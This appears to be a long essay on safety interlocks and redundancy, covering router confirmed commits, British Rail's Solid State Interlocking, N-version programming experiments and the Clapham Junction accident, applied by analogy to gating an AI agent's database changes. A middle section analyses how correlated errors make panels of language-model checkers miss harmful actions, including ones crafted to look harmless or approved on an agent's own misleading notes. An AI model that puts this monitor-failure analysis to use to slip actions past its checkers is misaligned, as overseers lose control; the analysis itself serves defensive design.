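Network engineers often change a router's settings remotely, through the router itself, so a mistake can cut off the connection they would need to correct it. Juniper's router manual *Commit the Configuration* describes a command for this, "commit confirmed". The new settings take effect at once, but the router restores the old ones after ten minutes unless the engineer confirms the change.

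Suppose an engineer enters the command at 14:00.

| Time | The change cuts her off | The change works and she confirms | The change works and she forgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | New settings start and her connection drops | New settings start | New settings start |
| 14:03 | She tries to log in and fails | She logs in again as a test, then confirms | She logs in again as a test, then answers the phone |
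| 14:10 | The router restores the old settings and she can log in | The new settings stay | The router removes a good change |

The command exists for the case in the first column. The training site Rayka demonstrates it by deleting a router's remote login service with a one-minute limit and letting the router restore it. The third column is a right-side failure, and evidently a common one. An engineer on the mailing list of NANOG, a group for network operators, sets a five-minute limit and then a three-minute egg timer, because otherwise he forgets. DeLong (2022), in *junos config commit question*, replied that one more command restores the lost change, since the router has saved that too.

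*Network Configuration Protocol (NETCONF)* (Enns, 2011), the internet standard for the same feature, is stricter. A device must restore the old settings as soon as the session that made the change ends, without waiting for the timer. Some good changes briefly interrupt the session, so an engineer can ask for the trial to continue after the interruption and confirm the change from a new session with an agreed code.

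Restoring old settings can also remove someone else's changes. If a colleague adds a firewall rule at 14:05 and the engineer never confirms, the rule may disappear at 14:10. Enns strongly advises locking the settings for this reason.

Even the meaning of "old settings" was unclear. If the engineer makes a second trial change at 14:08, the timer restarts and runs out at 14:18. In 2013 someone asked on a mailing list of the IETF, which publishes the standard, whether the device should then return to its state before the first change or before the second. Under a correction that the IETF is holding for the next revision, the device returns to its state before the first change.

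Software can also send the confirmation. Juniper's *Confirmed-commit from Junos Space Network Management Platform* describes a management program that makes trial changes by default and sends the confirmation immediately after each one. A confirmation sent that quickly can show that the program still reaches the router, but it is little evidence that the network behind the router works. An agent that confirmed its own changes this way would have the same weakness as a watchdog loop that tests nothing.

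### Jobs that expiry leaves half done

An agent's permission can expire safely if the system can stay indefinitely in the state that results. If the permission expires while the agent is copying rows, the new table is incomplete, but the old one is intact and customers notice nothing. If it expires during the drop, before the database has committed, the transaction rolls back.

Other steps have no safe stopping point between them. If the permission runs out after the agent has switched the website to the new table but before it has switched the billing program, the two will go on using different tables. For a pair of steps like this, the gate should check before the first one that the permission will last through both, or have a tested way to reverse the first. A longer permission makes an interruption less likely but gives a faulty agent more time to act. A stop can also do harm when nothing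 is half done, as several cloud outages have shown.

VPI always falls back to the same condition, with its outputs off, whereas a router returns to its earlier settings, which can be risky. If the engineer's change closed a security hole, forgetting to confirm the change reopens it. The router can go back only because it saves up to 49 sets of earlier settings. A database that has committed a drop may have no earlier copy to restore, so the gate's permission must be able to expire before the commit.

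## Two-out-of-three voting: British Rail's Solid State Interlocking

British Rail used three processors and let any two outvote the third, rather than surrounding one processor with checks as GRS had. Its engineers wanted to stop building relay interlockings, which filled large equipment rooms and which they expected to become more expensive as other industries gave up relays. Rail Engineer's *Forty years of Solid State Interlocking* (2025) traces the replacement to a triplicated clock that Alan Cribbens, a British Rail researcher, demonstrated in Leeds in 1977. The Solid State Interlocking, or SSI, was first used with radio signalling at Dingwall in Scotland in 1984 and began controlling ordinary signals at Leamington Spa on 8 September 1985. About 600 are still in use worldwide.

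*Solid-state interlocking (SSI)* (Cribbens, 1987) describes how Cribbens's team tried to make the system both safe and reliable. These aims are separate, since an interlocking that holds every signal at red is safe but useless, so the team used different arrangements in different parts of the system.

### Three processors in the cabinet, two at the track

The three interlocking processors have the same hardware and run the same program with the same rules. Each one calculates every command to the signals and points and compares all three sets of results, so the vote doesn't depend on a single device. If one processor disagrees with the other two, the system disconnects it and trains run as before.

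The remaining two processors keep the signals working for as long as they agree. If another fails, the interlocking shuts down and every signal goes to red, according to ARTC's *Solid State Interlocking (SSI)* (2005), an Australian track operator's maintenance standard. A technician can prevent this by replacing the first failed processor before a second one fails. The replacement starts with no record of where the trains are or which routes are locked. According to Morley, the two working processors therefore update it before it comes online.

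Commands travel by cable to modules beside the line, each of which typically controls one signal or a few sets of points. Each module has two processors, so it can detect a disagreement between them but can't identify which one is wrong. If they disagree about an input, such as whether a track section is empty, the module sets that input to its most restrictive state. If a signal module's output circuits fail, it lights the red lamp. A points module with the same fault leaves the points where they are, presumably because moving them under a train could derail it.

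Gerstinger, Kantz and Scherrer, engineers at the signalling company Thales, describe a newer railway computer that can use either two-out-of-two comparison or two-out-of-three voting. They rate the two as equally safe, but only voting lets the system keep running after a fault. That probably explains why British Rail used voting in the central interlocking, where a failure stops a whole station, but not in the trackside modules, where a failure delays trains at one place.

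Designers also have to decide how much of the system to stop when the units disagree. Durmuş and colleagues explain in a comparison of voting strategies that a system can compare the units' decisions as a whole and set everything to its safe value after any mismatch. It can instead compare them bit by bit and make only the disputed items safe, which keeps more trains moving.

SSI has two more processors to pass on the signaller's requests, one of them on standby. If both fail, the panel goes dark and nobody can set a new route, but the interlocking keeps working and trains continue along the routes already set.

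### A command every second

The interlocking contacts its trackside modules in turn. A full polling cycle has 64 slots, one for diagnostics and one for each of up to 63 modules. In each slot the interlocking sends one command and reads one reply. A slot lasts at least 9.5 milliseconds, so a cycle takes at least 608 milliseconds.

If the interlocking finishes this work early, it uses the spare time to process one request from the signaller. Processing the request can extend the slot to up to 30 milliseconds, but the whole cycle must stay within a second. If the gap between messages is too long, the trackside modules treat it as a broken cable and put their equipment into its safe state. Permission therefore expires at the trackside, much as it does in VPI.

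### What survives a restart

After a power cut, some of the interlocking's memory may be intact. The start-up program compares the memories of the three processors and chooses one of three restart modes.

| Mode | Typical occasion | What the interlocking keeps | How service resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Power first switched on | Nothing | A technician enables it |
| 2 | Short power cut | Technicians' restrictions | Automatically, after four minutes |
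| 3 | Short power cut | Technicians' restrictions and the record of which routes are set | Immediately |

Technicians' restrictions are temporary bans, such as barring a route while a crew repairs the track. In mode 1, the interlocking starts with every possible restriction in force and every path over the track locked. A technician then lifts the restrictions by hand. The four minutes in mode 2 give every train time to stop. After a total shutdown, ARTC requires the maintainer to use a written log to re-enter any restrictions that were in force when the interlocking failed.

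None of the modes relies on the old track readings, because trains may have moved while the power was off. A migration gate restarting after a crash could apply the same priorities. It would keep an engineer's instruction to leave a table alone and discard the result of any comparison made before the crash. If it couldn't recover the instruction, it would treat every table as protected until someone instructed otherwise.

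### Two interlockings and one route

An SSI can handle only 63 modules, so a large station needs several SSIs, and some routes cross from one interlocking's area into the next. The two interlockings exchange messages to lock a shared route. Morley found that this exchange could end dangerously even when every processor was working correctly.

Suppose a route starts in the area of an interlocking called East and ends in the area of another called West.

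1. East checks that its half is available, starts a timer and sends West a request. It does not lock anything yet.
2. West checks its own half, locks it and sends an acknowledgement.
3. East receives the acknowledgement. If the timer shows less than five seconds and its half is still available, East locks its half, and the signal at the start of the route can clear.

If something goes wrong and only West's half is locked, trains wait. If only East's half is locked, a train may get a green signal while West can still move the points ahead for another train. Morley judged that a train reaching points set the wrong way would probably derail.

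A late acknowledgement can cause this. Suppose West locks its half of route A, but the acknowledgement is delayed by more than five seconds and East's timer stops. East then tells West to release its half, which can happen if the signaller requested the route again while an earlier train was still on it. Next, the signaller asks for route B, which crosses the same boundary, and the timer restarts from zero. When East processes the acknowledgement for route A, the timer shows one second. The timer records only how recently East sent a request, not which one, so East locks its half of route A even though West's half is free.

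Morley thought such long delays were hardly credible in normal running, though they could build up on a route that crossed several boundaries while the link was losing messages. The interlockings send each request and acknowledgement twice in case one is lost, which makes another failure possible. The first copy of the acknowledgement locks route A and stops the timer. The signaller realises it is the wrong route, cancels it and asks for route B, which restarts the timer. The second copy then arrives and locks East's half of route A again, after West has released its half. This failure depends less on unlucky timing, and Morley suggested it might be the more serious hazard.

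He noticed the late-acknowledgement flaw while writing the protocol as eight general rules. He did not suspect the other flaw until he used a model checker to test a supposedly repaired design. A model checker is a program that searches the states a model can reach for one that breaks a stated rule. The rule was that East's half is never locked while West's is free. He tried several versions, counting time in one-second polling cycles.

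| Link between the interlockings | Waiting messages expire after | Timer limit | Second copies ignored | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Never | 5 cycles | No | Unsafe |
| Perfect | 2 cycles | 5 cycles | No | Unsafe |
| Perfect | 1 cycle | 5 cycles | No | Safe |
| Loses messages, sends each twice | 1 cycle | 5 cycles | No | Unsafe |
| Loses messages, sends each twice | 1 cycle | 7 cycles | No | Unsafe |
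| Loses messages, sends each twice | 1 cycle | 7 cycles | Yes | Safe |

A longer timer helps even though it gives East more time to accept an old acknowledgement. The late-acknowledgement failure happens only when the acknowledgement arrives after the timer has stopped and another request has restarted it. Lost messages can delay the exchange by up to six cycles, so a seven-cycle limit keeps the original timer running until any acknowledgement has arrived.

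Morley's first repair filtered out second copies of messages, but it could also discard repeated requests to release a route. This might have left West's half locked until the signaller intervened. He then narrowed the filter to drop only the second of two identical messages in a row, and proved that the narrower filter was still safe.

The proof covers two interlockings and routes in one direction only. The danger may also have been smaller than a derailment suggests. West continually reports the state of its track and signals to East, so the false green would last only a few seconds if the other signalling rules were correct. British Rail began an internal review of the risk, but its results were not available when Morley finished his thesis in 1996.

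The same mistake would be easy to make in the database migration. Suppose the gate sends the billing program a request to stop using the old table, receives no reply, signals it to continue and tries again later. If the reply to the first request arrives during the second attempt, the gate may drop a table that billing is still using. The gate can prevent this by including a new random number in each attempt, as it did for the table comparison. SSI's messages carried only eight bits each, which left little room for such a number.

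### What the vote gains

Let *p* be the probability that one unit gets a decision wrong, and suppose the units err independently. Two-out-of-three voting gives a wrong result if two or three units err. There are three possible pairs, so the probability of exactly two errors is 3*p*²(1 − *p*). The probability of three errors is *p*³, so the total probability of a wrong result is 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

This formula applies both to wrong permissions, which are wrong-side failures, and to wrong refusals, which are right-side failures. Two-out-of-two comparison treats them differently. It gives a wrong permission only if both units err, with probability *p*², but it gives a wrong refusal if either one errs, with probability 2*p* − *p*². If *p* is 0.01 for both kinds of error, the results are:

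| Arrangement | Wrong permissions per million unsafe requests | Wrong refusals per million safe requests |
|---|---|---|
| One unit | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Two-out-of-two | 100 | 19,900 |
| Two-out-of-three | 298 | 298 |

By this arithmetic, a pair gives wrong permissions about a third as often as a voting trio. But it refuses safe requests nearly 67 times as often, so the third unit is there mainly to keep the railway running.

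The benefit is larger when failures are permanent and technicians repair them quickly. Rail Engineer reports that SSI equipment runs for an average of ten years between failures. If that held for each processor, and failures were independent, an interlocking with one processor would stop about once every ten years, and one with two processors that both had to work would stop about once every five. With three processors, the average time between shutdowns would be about 18,000 years if a technician replaced each failed processor within eight hours. If replacement took a month, the average would fall to about 200 years.

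This depends on finding the first fault before a second one combines with it, the danger Oehler described in relay circuits. SSI's program therefore tests the hardware during every slot of the polling cycle. The Thales computer that Gerstinger and colleagues describe runs similar tests in the background on its processors, memory, clocks and disks.

### Errors that all three share

Units in the same cabinet don't fail entirely independently. A power surge can damage all three, and a mistake in their shared program will affect all three in the same way. Engineers call this common-cause failure, and a simple way to model it is to assume that some share of each unit's errors occurs in all three at once.

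Suppose 5 per cent of errors are shared. With *p* at 0.01, shared errors cause 500 wrong permissions in a million, and voting removes none of them. Under two-out-of-three voting, independent errors add about 270, bringing the total to about 770 instead of 298. Under two-out-of-two, the total rises from 100 to about 590. Shared errors make up roughly two-thirds of the first total and 85 per cent of the second.

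More reliable units widen the gap between shared and independent errors. If *p* falls to 0.0001, shared errors cause five wrong permissions in a million, about 185 times as many as independent errors cause in the two-out-of-three arrangement. If 5 per cent of a unit's errors are shared, no voting scheme can cut wrong permissions by more than a factor of twenty, however many units it has.

SSI's three processors run identical software, so a programming error would make them agree on the wrong answer. To guard against this, British Rail kept the program small and checked it thoroughly. The program is about 20 kilobytes and runs its tasks in a fixed order without external interrupts, which made it easier to analyse. Using three different programs could also protect against such errors, but only if their programmers make different mistakes.

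The signalling rules are also identical in all three processors, so voting can't catch a mistake in them. When Morley ran his automatic prover on the rules for releasing track at Leamington Spa, it rejected two. One rejection came from an error in his statement of what counted as safe. The other rule appeared to lack a condition, but without the station's track plan he couldn't tell whether the omission was deliberate. More recently, *Formal verification of railway interlocking and its safety case* reports that a tool called SafeCap has checked the rules of 26 main-line interlockings. Railways use SafeCap in addition to manual checking and testing.

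The vote would also fail to catch the protocol flaws Morley found. All three of East's processors would receive the same late acknowledgement, apply the same rule and vote to lock the route. Three copies of a migration gate that only counted rows would likewise all vote to drop the old table.

### One dangerous failure in 100,000 years

Railway standards now grade safety functions by safety integrity level, from 1 to 4. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026) lists the hazard rate allowed at each level. At level 4, the highest, each function must have fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours, or about 11,000 years. The band extends down to one failure per billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Each lower level allows ten times as many failures as the level above it. On the Copenhagen Metro, interlocking is a level 4 function and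 control of the train doors is level 3.

These rates are less extreme than they sound, because a railway has many installations. If each of the 600 SSIs counted as one function and only just met level 4, one of them would fail dangerously about every 19 years.

Engineers can't establish from service records alone that a design fails dangerously less than once in 100 million hours. To be 95 per cent confident of that, they would need roughly 300 million hours without a dangerous failure. Six hundred interlockings running for forty years would accumulate only about 210 million. Engineers therefore have to analyse the design as well, and an estimate that assumes independent failures can be wrong by a large factor.

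Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, who work for the train manufacturer Alstom, say that railways do not currently use AI for safety-critical functions. They point out that AI models typically aim for an accuracy of 80 to 99 per cent, far short of what the levels demand. Accuracy per decision can be roughly converted to hazards per hour. If a gate uses a model that is right 99 per cent of the time and faces one unsafe request an hour, a single copy would wrongly permit one about every four days. Three copies with independent errors, voting two out of three, would do so about every 20 weeks. If 5 per cent of each copy's errors were common to all three, they would do so about every eight weeks.

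## Whether redundant checkers fail independently: the Knight–Leveson experiment and language models

British Rail's three processors ran the same program, so voting among them could not correct a mistake in it. In the 1970s Algirdas Avizienis and Liming Chen, at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), proposed a remedy called N-version programming. Several teams write the program separately from one specification, and a vote among the versions' outputs decides the result. The method relies on the teams making different mistakes.

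Engineers soon put the idea to use. By the mid-1980s Airbus had two different programs controlling the slats and flaps of its A310 airliner. Swedish State Railways ran two programs for the signals around Gothenburg and turned the signals red if the programs disagreed.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In 1984, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently, and in 1986 they published the experiment in full as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine versions of the program, and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote eighteen. The program was part of an imaginary anti-missile system. It took up to 100 radar echoes, treated them as points on a plane, checked fifteen geometric conditions and decided whether to launch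 an interceptor. One condition was whether a set of points would fit inside a circle of a given size.

The researchers tried to test independence fairly. They cleaned up a specification from an earlier experiment and told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests before it joined the collection, since a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them.

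Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a trusted program. Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. The worst failed 9,656 times.

The test of independence starts from these individual failure rates. If program *i* fails with probability *p*ᵢ and the programs fail independently, the probability that none fails on a given input is the product of all the (1 − *p*ᵢ) terms. A similar calculation gives the probability that exactly one fails, and subtracting both from 1 gives the probability that two or more fail. If these 27 programs failed independently, two or more would be expected to fail on about 126 inputs in a million. The actual number was 1,255, including two inputs on which eight programs failed. The difference is about 100 standard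 deviations, and Knight and Leveson needed only 2.33 to reject independence with 99 per cent confidence.

Many of the shared faults were mistakes in geometry. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one point between the lines to the other two. The angle should be 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This fault made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Other faults appeared in only one version. For example, one programmer forgot to set a function's result on one path through the code, so the function returned whatever was in memory. A majority vote among three versions would correct a slip like that if the other two were right, but it wouldn't correct a misunderstanding that two of them shared.

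### The dispute

Avizienis and three of his former students criticized the experiment for years, and Knight and Leveson answered them point by point around 1990 in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The main complaint was that the students who wrote the programs had worked too casually, and that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults before the test. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs had an average failure rate of 0.07 per cent, compared with 27 per cent in the one UCLA experiment with a comparable published figure. They admitted that the comparison might be unfair, because UCLA may have chosen difficult inputs.

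The critics also cited a UCLA study of six flight-control programs. The 82 faults that the teams removed before acceptance included only one identical pair. But a voter compares outputs, and two different faults can cause wrong outputs on the same input. The study apparently never tested whether the programs failed independently. Its 64-page specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ than Knight and Leveson's six-page specification did.

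Another critic, Mark Joseph, argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only when a majority make the same error, so programs that are wrong in different ways should not count. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that produces no result has also failed. Joseph's point has some merit for an interlock, which can block an action when its checkers disagree. But it doesn't apply to checkers that answer only yes or no, because any two that wrongly answer yes have given the same answer.

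The objection that the programmers were students was fair, but it applied equally to the UCLA experiments. One Irvine programmer had more than ten years of professional experience, yet that programmer's program shared failures with one by a Virginia student who had no professional experience. A NASA-led group later repeated the analysis on 20 programs written at four universities using a method similar to UCLA's, and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

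Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, thinks the Knight–Leveson task may have been close to a worst case because the launch program joins many of its conditions with OR. If one condition is true, the combined result is true whatever the others are, so a mistake in another condition stays hidden. Two programs with unrelated mistakes will therefore tend to fail on the same inputs, those where no other condition hides the mistakes.

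The NASA programs had little scope for this kind of masking, but they still failed together, largely because programmers had misunderstood the specification or the problem. On average, three of them voting together failed only about four times less often than a single program. In a later flight-control experiment with better testing, the improvement was about thirteenfold. Voting between versions therefore helps, but nobody can calculate how much by multiplying their failure rates. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment could justify assuming independence at the failure rates the most critical systems need.

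### A checker with a different job

Bishop considered railway interlocking a good candidate for diverse software because its inputs are on-or-off values and its requirements are well established. The Austrian ELEKTRA interlocking uses diversity differently from N-version programming. Alcatel Austria began developing it in 1985 and put the first one into service in 1989. In *The ELEKTRA railway signalling system*, Kantz and Koza (1995) describe two channels of different design, with triplicated hardware. About 15 were in operation by 1995. Thales' product page *LockTrac 6111 ESTW L90* lists ELEKTRA at safety integrity level 4.

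One channel acts as the interlocking, taking the signaller's request and deciding what to command. The other, which engineers call a safety bag, is an expert system, a program that applies a list of written rules. It checks the command that the first channel proposes against safety rules that engineers wrote separately, without working out how to set the route itself.

Checking an answer is usually much easier than finding one. Finding two numbers that multiply to give 8,633 takes some searching, but checking 89 and 97 takes one multiplication, and a slip in the search is unlikely to reappear in the multiplication. Knight and Leveson's programmers all had to solve the same geometry, so whatever was hard for one of them was hard for the rest. A checker with a simpler task avoids many of the hard parts, and its rules can be short enough for people to review properly. This is a reason to expect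 fewer shared mistakes, but we would still have to measure how many remain.

The two channels still share track-circuit data and the railway's rules. If a track circuit falsely reports an empty section, both channels may act on it, and if the rules lack a condition, both sets of software may lack it. Bishop therefore suggests making whole protective systems different where possible. A nuclear reactor, for example, can have both shutdown rods and boronated water.

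In the database migration, a second agent asked to compare the tables would be repeating the same task, and it might count rows too. A safety bag could apply a cruder rule, that no column may have fewer filled-in values in the new table than in the old one. This rule doesn't depend on how the agent moved the data, and it would block the drop because the phone numbers are missing.

### How often models make the same mistake

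One way to build redundant checkers is to use language models from different companies. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined how much such models differ. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. They also had 20 models rate 1,800 résumé-job pairs.

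For each pair of models, they counted how often both gave the same wrong answer to the questions that both got wrong. On the leaderboard with 71 models, this happened 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if the models had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On the larger leaderboard, where questions mostly had ten options, it happened 42 per cent of the time, compared with about 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, even when their companies and architectures differed.

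Part of this may come from errors in the answer key. If the key is wrong, two good models will both give the right answer, and the study will count it as a shared error. The measure also has limited use for a gate that can only answer "allow" or "block", because two wrong checkers will always agree. The useful figure for a gate is how often both are wrong at once.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how strongly errors are correlated across more recent models. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies, each judged which of two responses was better. On 400 pairs from a general test, they were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always err together. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On 300 pairs from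 a safety dataset, the correlation was 0.60.

Using models from different companies made little difference to the correlation. It averaged 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three of Google's Gemini models. Pairing a leading model with a small open one lowered it to 0.07, but the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time. A panel of eleven models that included them scored 91.5 per cent, below the 93.3 per cent of the three leading models alone.

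Adding judges doesn't help much either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By a standard formula, the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more similar judges could not raise that number above 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Some of these errors may have been reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and people often disagreed. Even so, the best single judge did about as well as the panel on one dataset and better on two others.

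### What voting removes

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the Knight–Leveson experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Each of 23 models attempted the original specification in three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 entry tests. Across a million inputs, two or more programs failed together on 429, compared with the 115 that would be expected if they failed independently.

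Once again the main shared fault was in the geometry. The programs had to check whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size. Many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points are nearly in line, that circle is far larger than the smallest one that contains them. Agents from different companies made this mistake, in all three languages.

The researchers then formed every possible trio from the 48 programs and let each trio vote.

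| | Single programs | Voting trios |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per million inputs | 387 | 131 |
| Share that never failed | 56% | 68% |
| Failures of the worst | 10,469 | 419 |

Voting eliminated the faults that only the worst program had, because the other two programs could always outvote it, but it did not eliminate the shared fault. Nearly every trio that failed did so 419 times, evidently because at least two of its members had calculated the wrong circle. Ron and colleagues conclude that voting is worthwhile, which seems right for ordinary software, where cutting failures by two-thirds is valuable.

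Sampling one model several times is cheaper than using several models, but it improves reliability less. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 short problems and kept the programs that passed a few basic tests. These had an average reliability of 0.88 across the problems, where 1 means no failures. A vote among three raised this to 0.90, and a vote among five to 0.91. That was a little over two-fifths of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all the programs in a vote came from the same model, the share was about a quarter, and rewording the prompt hardly helped. The programs also failed together more often on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows, and a safety check matters most on unusual inputs.

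These were short tasks, and in a long one small errors accumulate. An agent that takes 100 steps and gets each one wrong 1 per cent of the time will complete the run without an error about 37 per cent of the time. If it samples each step three times and follows the majority, and the errors are independent, that rises to 97 per cent. But if the model misunderstands one of the steps and gets it wrong 60 per cent of the time, voting raises the error rate at that step to 65 per cent, and extra samples raise it further.

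Voting can therefore make a long run much more reliable against occasional slips, but it can slightly increase the errors caused by a regular misconception. The vote also has to come before the action, because an agent can propose the drop command three times but run it only once.

### Three checkers on one gate

Suppose three models check each action that an agent proposes, and each one misses 5 per cent of harmful actions. If their misses have the correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured, a given pair of checkers will both miss 0.05² + 0.56 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 2.9 per cent, of harmful actions. When one checker in the pair misses a harmful action, the other therefore misses it about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent if they failed independently.

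The correlation between pairs of checkers does not determine how often all three miss the same harmful action, so the table shows two possibilities. In the first, the checkers act as a single checker on 56 per cent of actions and independently on the rest. In the second, how hard harmful actions are to recognise varies continuously, following a beta distribution, and the same actions are hard for all three checkers.

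| Rule for blocking an action | Missed per 10,000, independent | Missed per 10,000, checkers sometimes act as one | Missed per 10,000, difficulty varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker, which must object | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Three checkers, at least two must object | 73 | 312 | 447 |
| Three checkers, one objection is enough | 1 | 281 | 213 |

A majority vote would stop about 85 per cent of the harmful actions that a single checker lets through if the checkers' misses were independent, but between 11 and 38 per cent if they were correlated. The lower end looks more realistic, because in the general test by Hossain and colleagues, voting cut the error rate only from about 8 per cent to 6.7 per cent, a reduction of about a sixth.

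Letting any one checker block an action works better, but it causes more needless refusals. If each of three checkers independently objected to 5 per cent of harmless actions, the gate would refuse 14 per cent of them.

This analysis uses a correlation from a different task, choosing the better of two responses. Checkers' failures to catch harmful actions could be less correlated than that, or more correlated, particularly if an attacker has designed an action to look harmless to models in general.

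The three checkers would also normally read the same text: the proposed command, the instructions on what to block and a record of the agent's work so far. The agent often writes much of that record. In the migration, the record might contain a note that the row counts match and the comparison passed. Three models from three companies could each reason correctly from that note and approve the drop, because nothing in the text would show that the phone number column was empty. Replacing one model with a program that queries both tables would remove that checker's dependence on the note, although the program would still rely on the database connection to return data from the right tables.

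## Interlocks that failed unsafely: Clapham Junction 1988 and the Cambrian line 2017

A checker can work correctly and still fail to prevent an accident if something bypasses it, or if the people relying on it see outdated information. British railways have had a wrong-side failure of each kind. At Clapham Junction in London in 1988, a stray wire carried current around a relay that had correctly detected a train, and 35 people died. In a 2017 incident on the Cambrian line in Wales that hurt nobody, a signalling computer lost its temporary speed restrictions when it restarted, but a screen in the control centre still showed them in force.

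### The wire at Clapham Junction

In 1988 British Rail was replacing the signalling around Waterloo station, most of which dated from 1936. One of the new signals, WF138, stood just under a mile from Clapham Junction and protected two track sections, DL and DM. Each section had a relay in a room beside the signal box. The signal could show a proceed colour only if current reached it through the contacts of both relays.

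The old circuit had used relay DM alone. A wire ran from that relay to a fuse, and the circuit continued from the fuse to the signal. On Sunday 27 November, a senior technician connected new wires that took the current from DM through DL to the fuse. He should also have disconnected the old wire at both ends, cut it back, taped the bare end and tied it out of the way. Anthony Hidden, the barrister who led the public inquiry, found in *Investigation into the Clapham Junction Railway Accident* (1989) that the technician disconnected the wire only at the relay, pushed that end aside without taping it, and left the other end on the fuse.

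This did no harm for two weeks. On 11 December the same technician replaced the relay next to DM, and the work moved the old wire back against its former terminal. Current could now flow from DM to the fuse, bypassing DL.

| Position of the train ahead | Relay DL | Relay DM | Correct signal | Signal with the stray wire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond both sections | Up | Up | Proceed | Proceed |
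| On DL only | Down | Up | Red | Proceed |
| On DM only | Up | Down | Red | Red |

Early on Monday 12 December, trains were far enough apart that the fault did not matter. By eight o'clock they were due every two or three minutes. The driver of a train from Basingstoke saw WF138 turn red and stopped at the next signal to telephone the signalman, confident that WF138 would protect his train from behind. At about 8:10 a train from Poole passed WF138, which was showing a proceed colour, and came round a curve too close to the Basingstoke train to avoid hitting it. The collision pushed the Poole train into an empty train coming the other way. Nearly 500 people were injured. A fourth train stopped about 60 yards behind the wreckage, and WF138 was still yellow when the signal engineers arrived.

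The engineers could see through the relay's glass case that DL had dropped, as it should with a train on its section. Under the closed-circuit principle, current counts as proof that the track is empty, but the current holding the signal at yellow had bypassed DL. Even a track circuit clip on DL would have left the signal at yellow, because a clip works by dropping the same relay.

### The count nobody made

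Railways already had a check for this mistake, the wire count, which compares the number of wires on each terminal with the number on the wiring diagram. At Clapham, a count would have shown two wires on the fuse where the diagram had one. British Rail's written instruction on testing new signalling, SL-53, required a wire count, and good practice required someone other than the installer to do it.

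The tester carried out only a functional test, which checks that the equipment behaves as it should. That test could hardly have found the fault on 27 November, because the loose end wasn't touching its old terminal and the circuit worked properly. Only someone comparing the installation with its design would have noticed the extra wire.

The supervisor, who could also have done the count, spent the day working outside with a gang and never entered the relay room. The tester was filling a vacancy and thought wire counts were somebody else's job. He signed a certificate stating that the work had passed the tests in SL-53. His predecessor, who wrote the certificate, had never read SL-53. The region's former head of testing believed SL-53 was not yet in force, and admitted to a "blind spot" about wire counts. Hidden concluded that nobody would have done the count whichever of these three men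 had been in charge of testing.

The installer, the supervisor and the tester gave the system three layers of protection, but these had a common cause of failure. Each person left the independent count to somebody else or did not know that anyone had to do it.

Some of the technician's mistakes were habits. In sixteen years on the railway, nobody had told him to cut back old wires or tie them away. Leaving the wire on the fuse was out of character, and Hidden thought an interruption had probably made him forget it. Constant weekend work had probably dulled his concentration too. In the thirteen weeks before the accident, 28 per cent of the workforce had worked every day, and another 34 per cent had taken one day off a fortnight.

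British Rail had also had a warning in November 1985, when a signal near Oxted, south of London, wrongly showed green. One cause was that an installer had connected two wires to a terminal that should have had one. An internal report called for full wire counts. Managers circulated the finding but ran no training course on testing in the three years before Clapham.

Hidden made 93 recommendations. One was that every new signalling scheme should have a single, clearly identified person in charge of the whole project. Another was that signalmen should be able to turn all automatic signals red in an emergency, which they could not do with WF138. The inquiry also led to major changes in how railways design, install and test signalling.

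### Double switching

The circuit at Clapham had another weakness. Electricity needs a complete loop, and the track relays interrupted only one side of it. Double switching puts contacts from each relay in both sides:

```
Single switching
  live ---[DM]---[DL]---( signal relay )------------------ return

Double switching
  live ---[DM]---[DL]---( signal relay )---[DL]---[DM]--- return
```

When a train enters DL in the second circuit, the relay opens the loop in two places. If a stray wire bypasses the first DL contact, the other one is still open, so the signal still turns red. A dangerous failure would need a second stray wire, on the return side.

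The method also helps with faults that are hard to test for. A landslip detector, for example, is a wire that runs through an embankment and breaks if the ground moves. Wet earth can carry current across the break and hide the landslip. If the detector breaks both sides of the circuit, wet earth will probably blow a fuse or short out the relay instead, either of which gives the warning.

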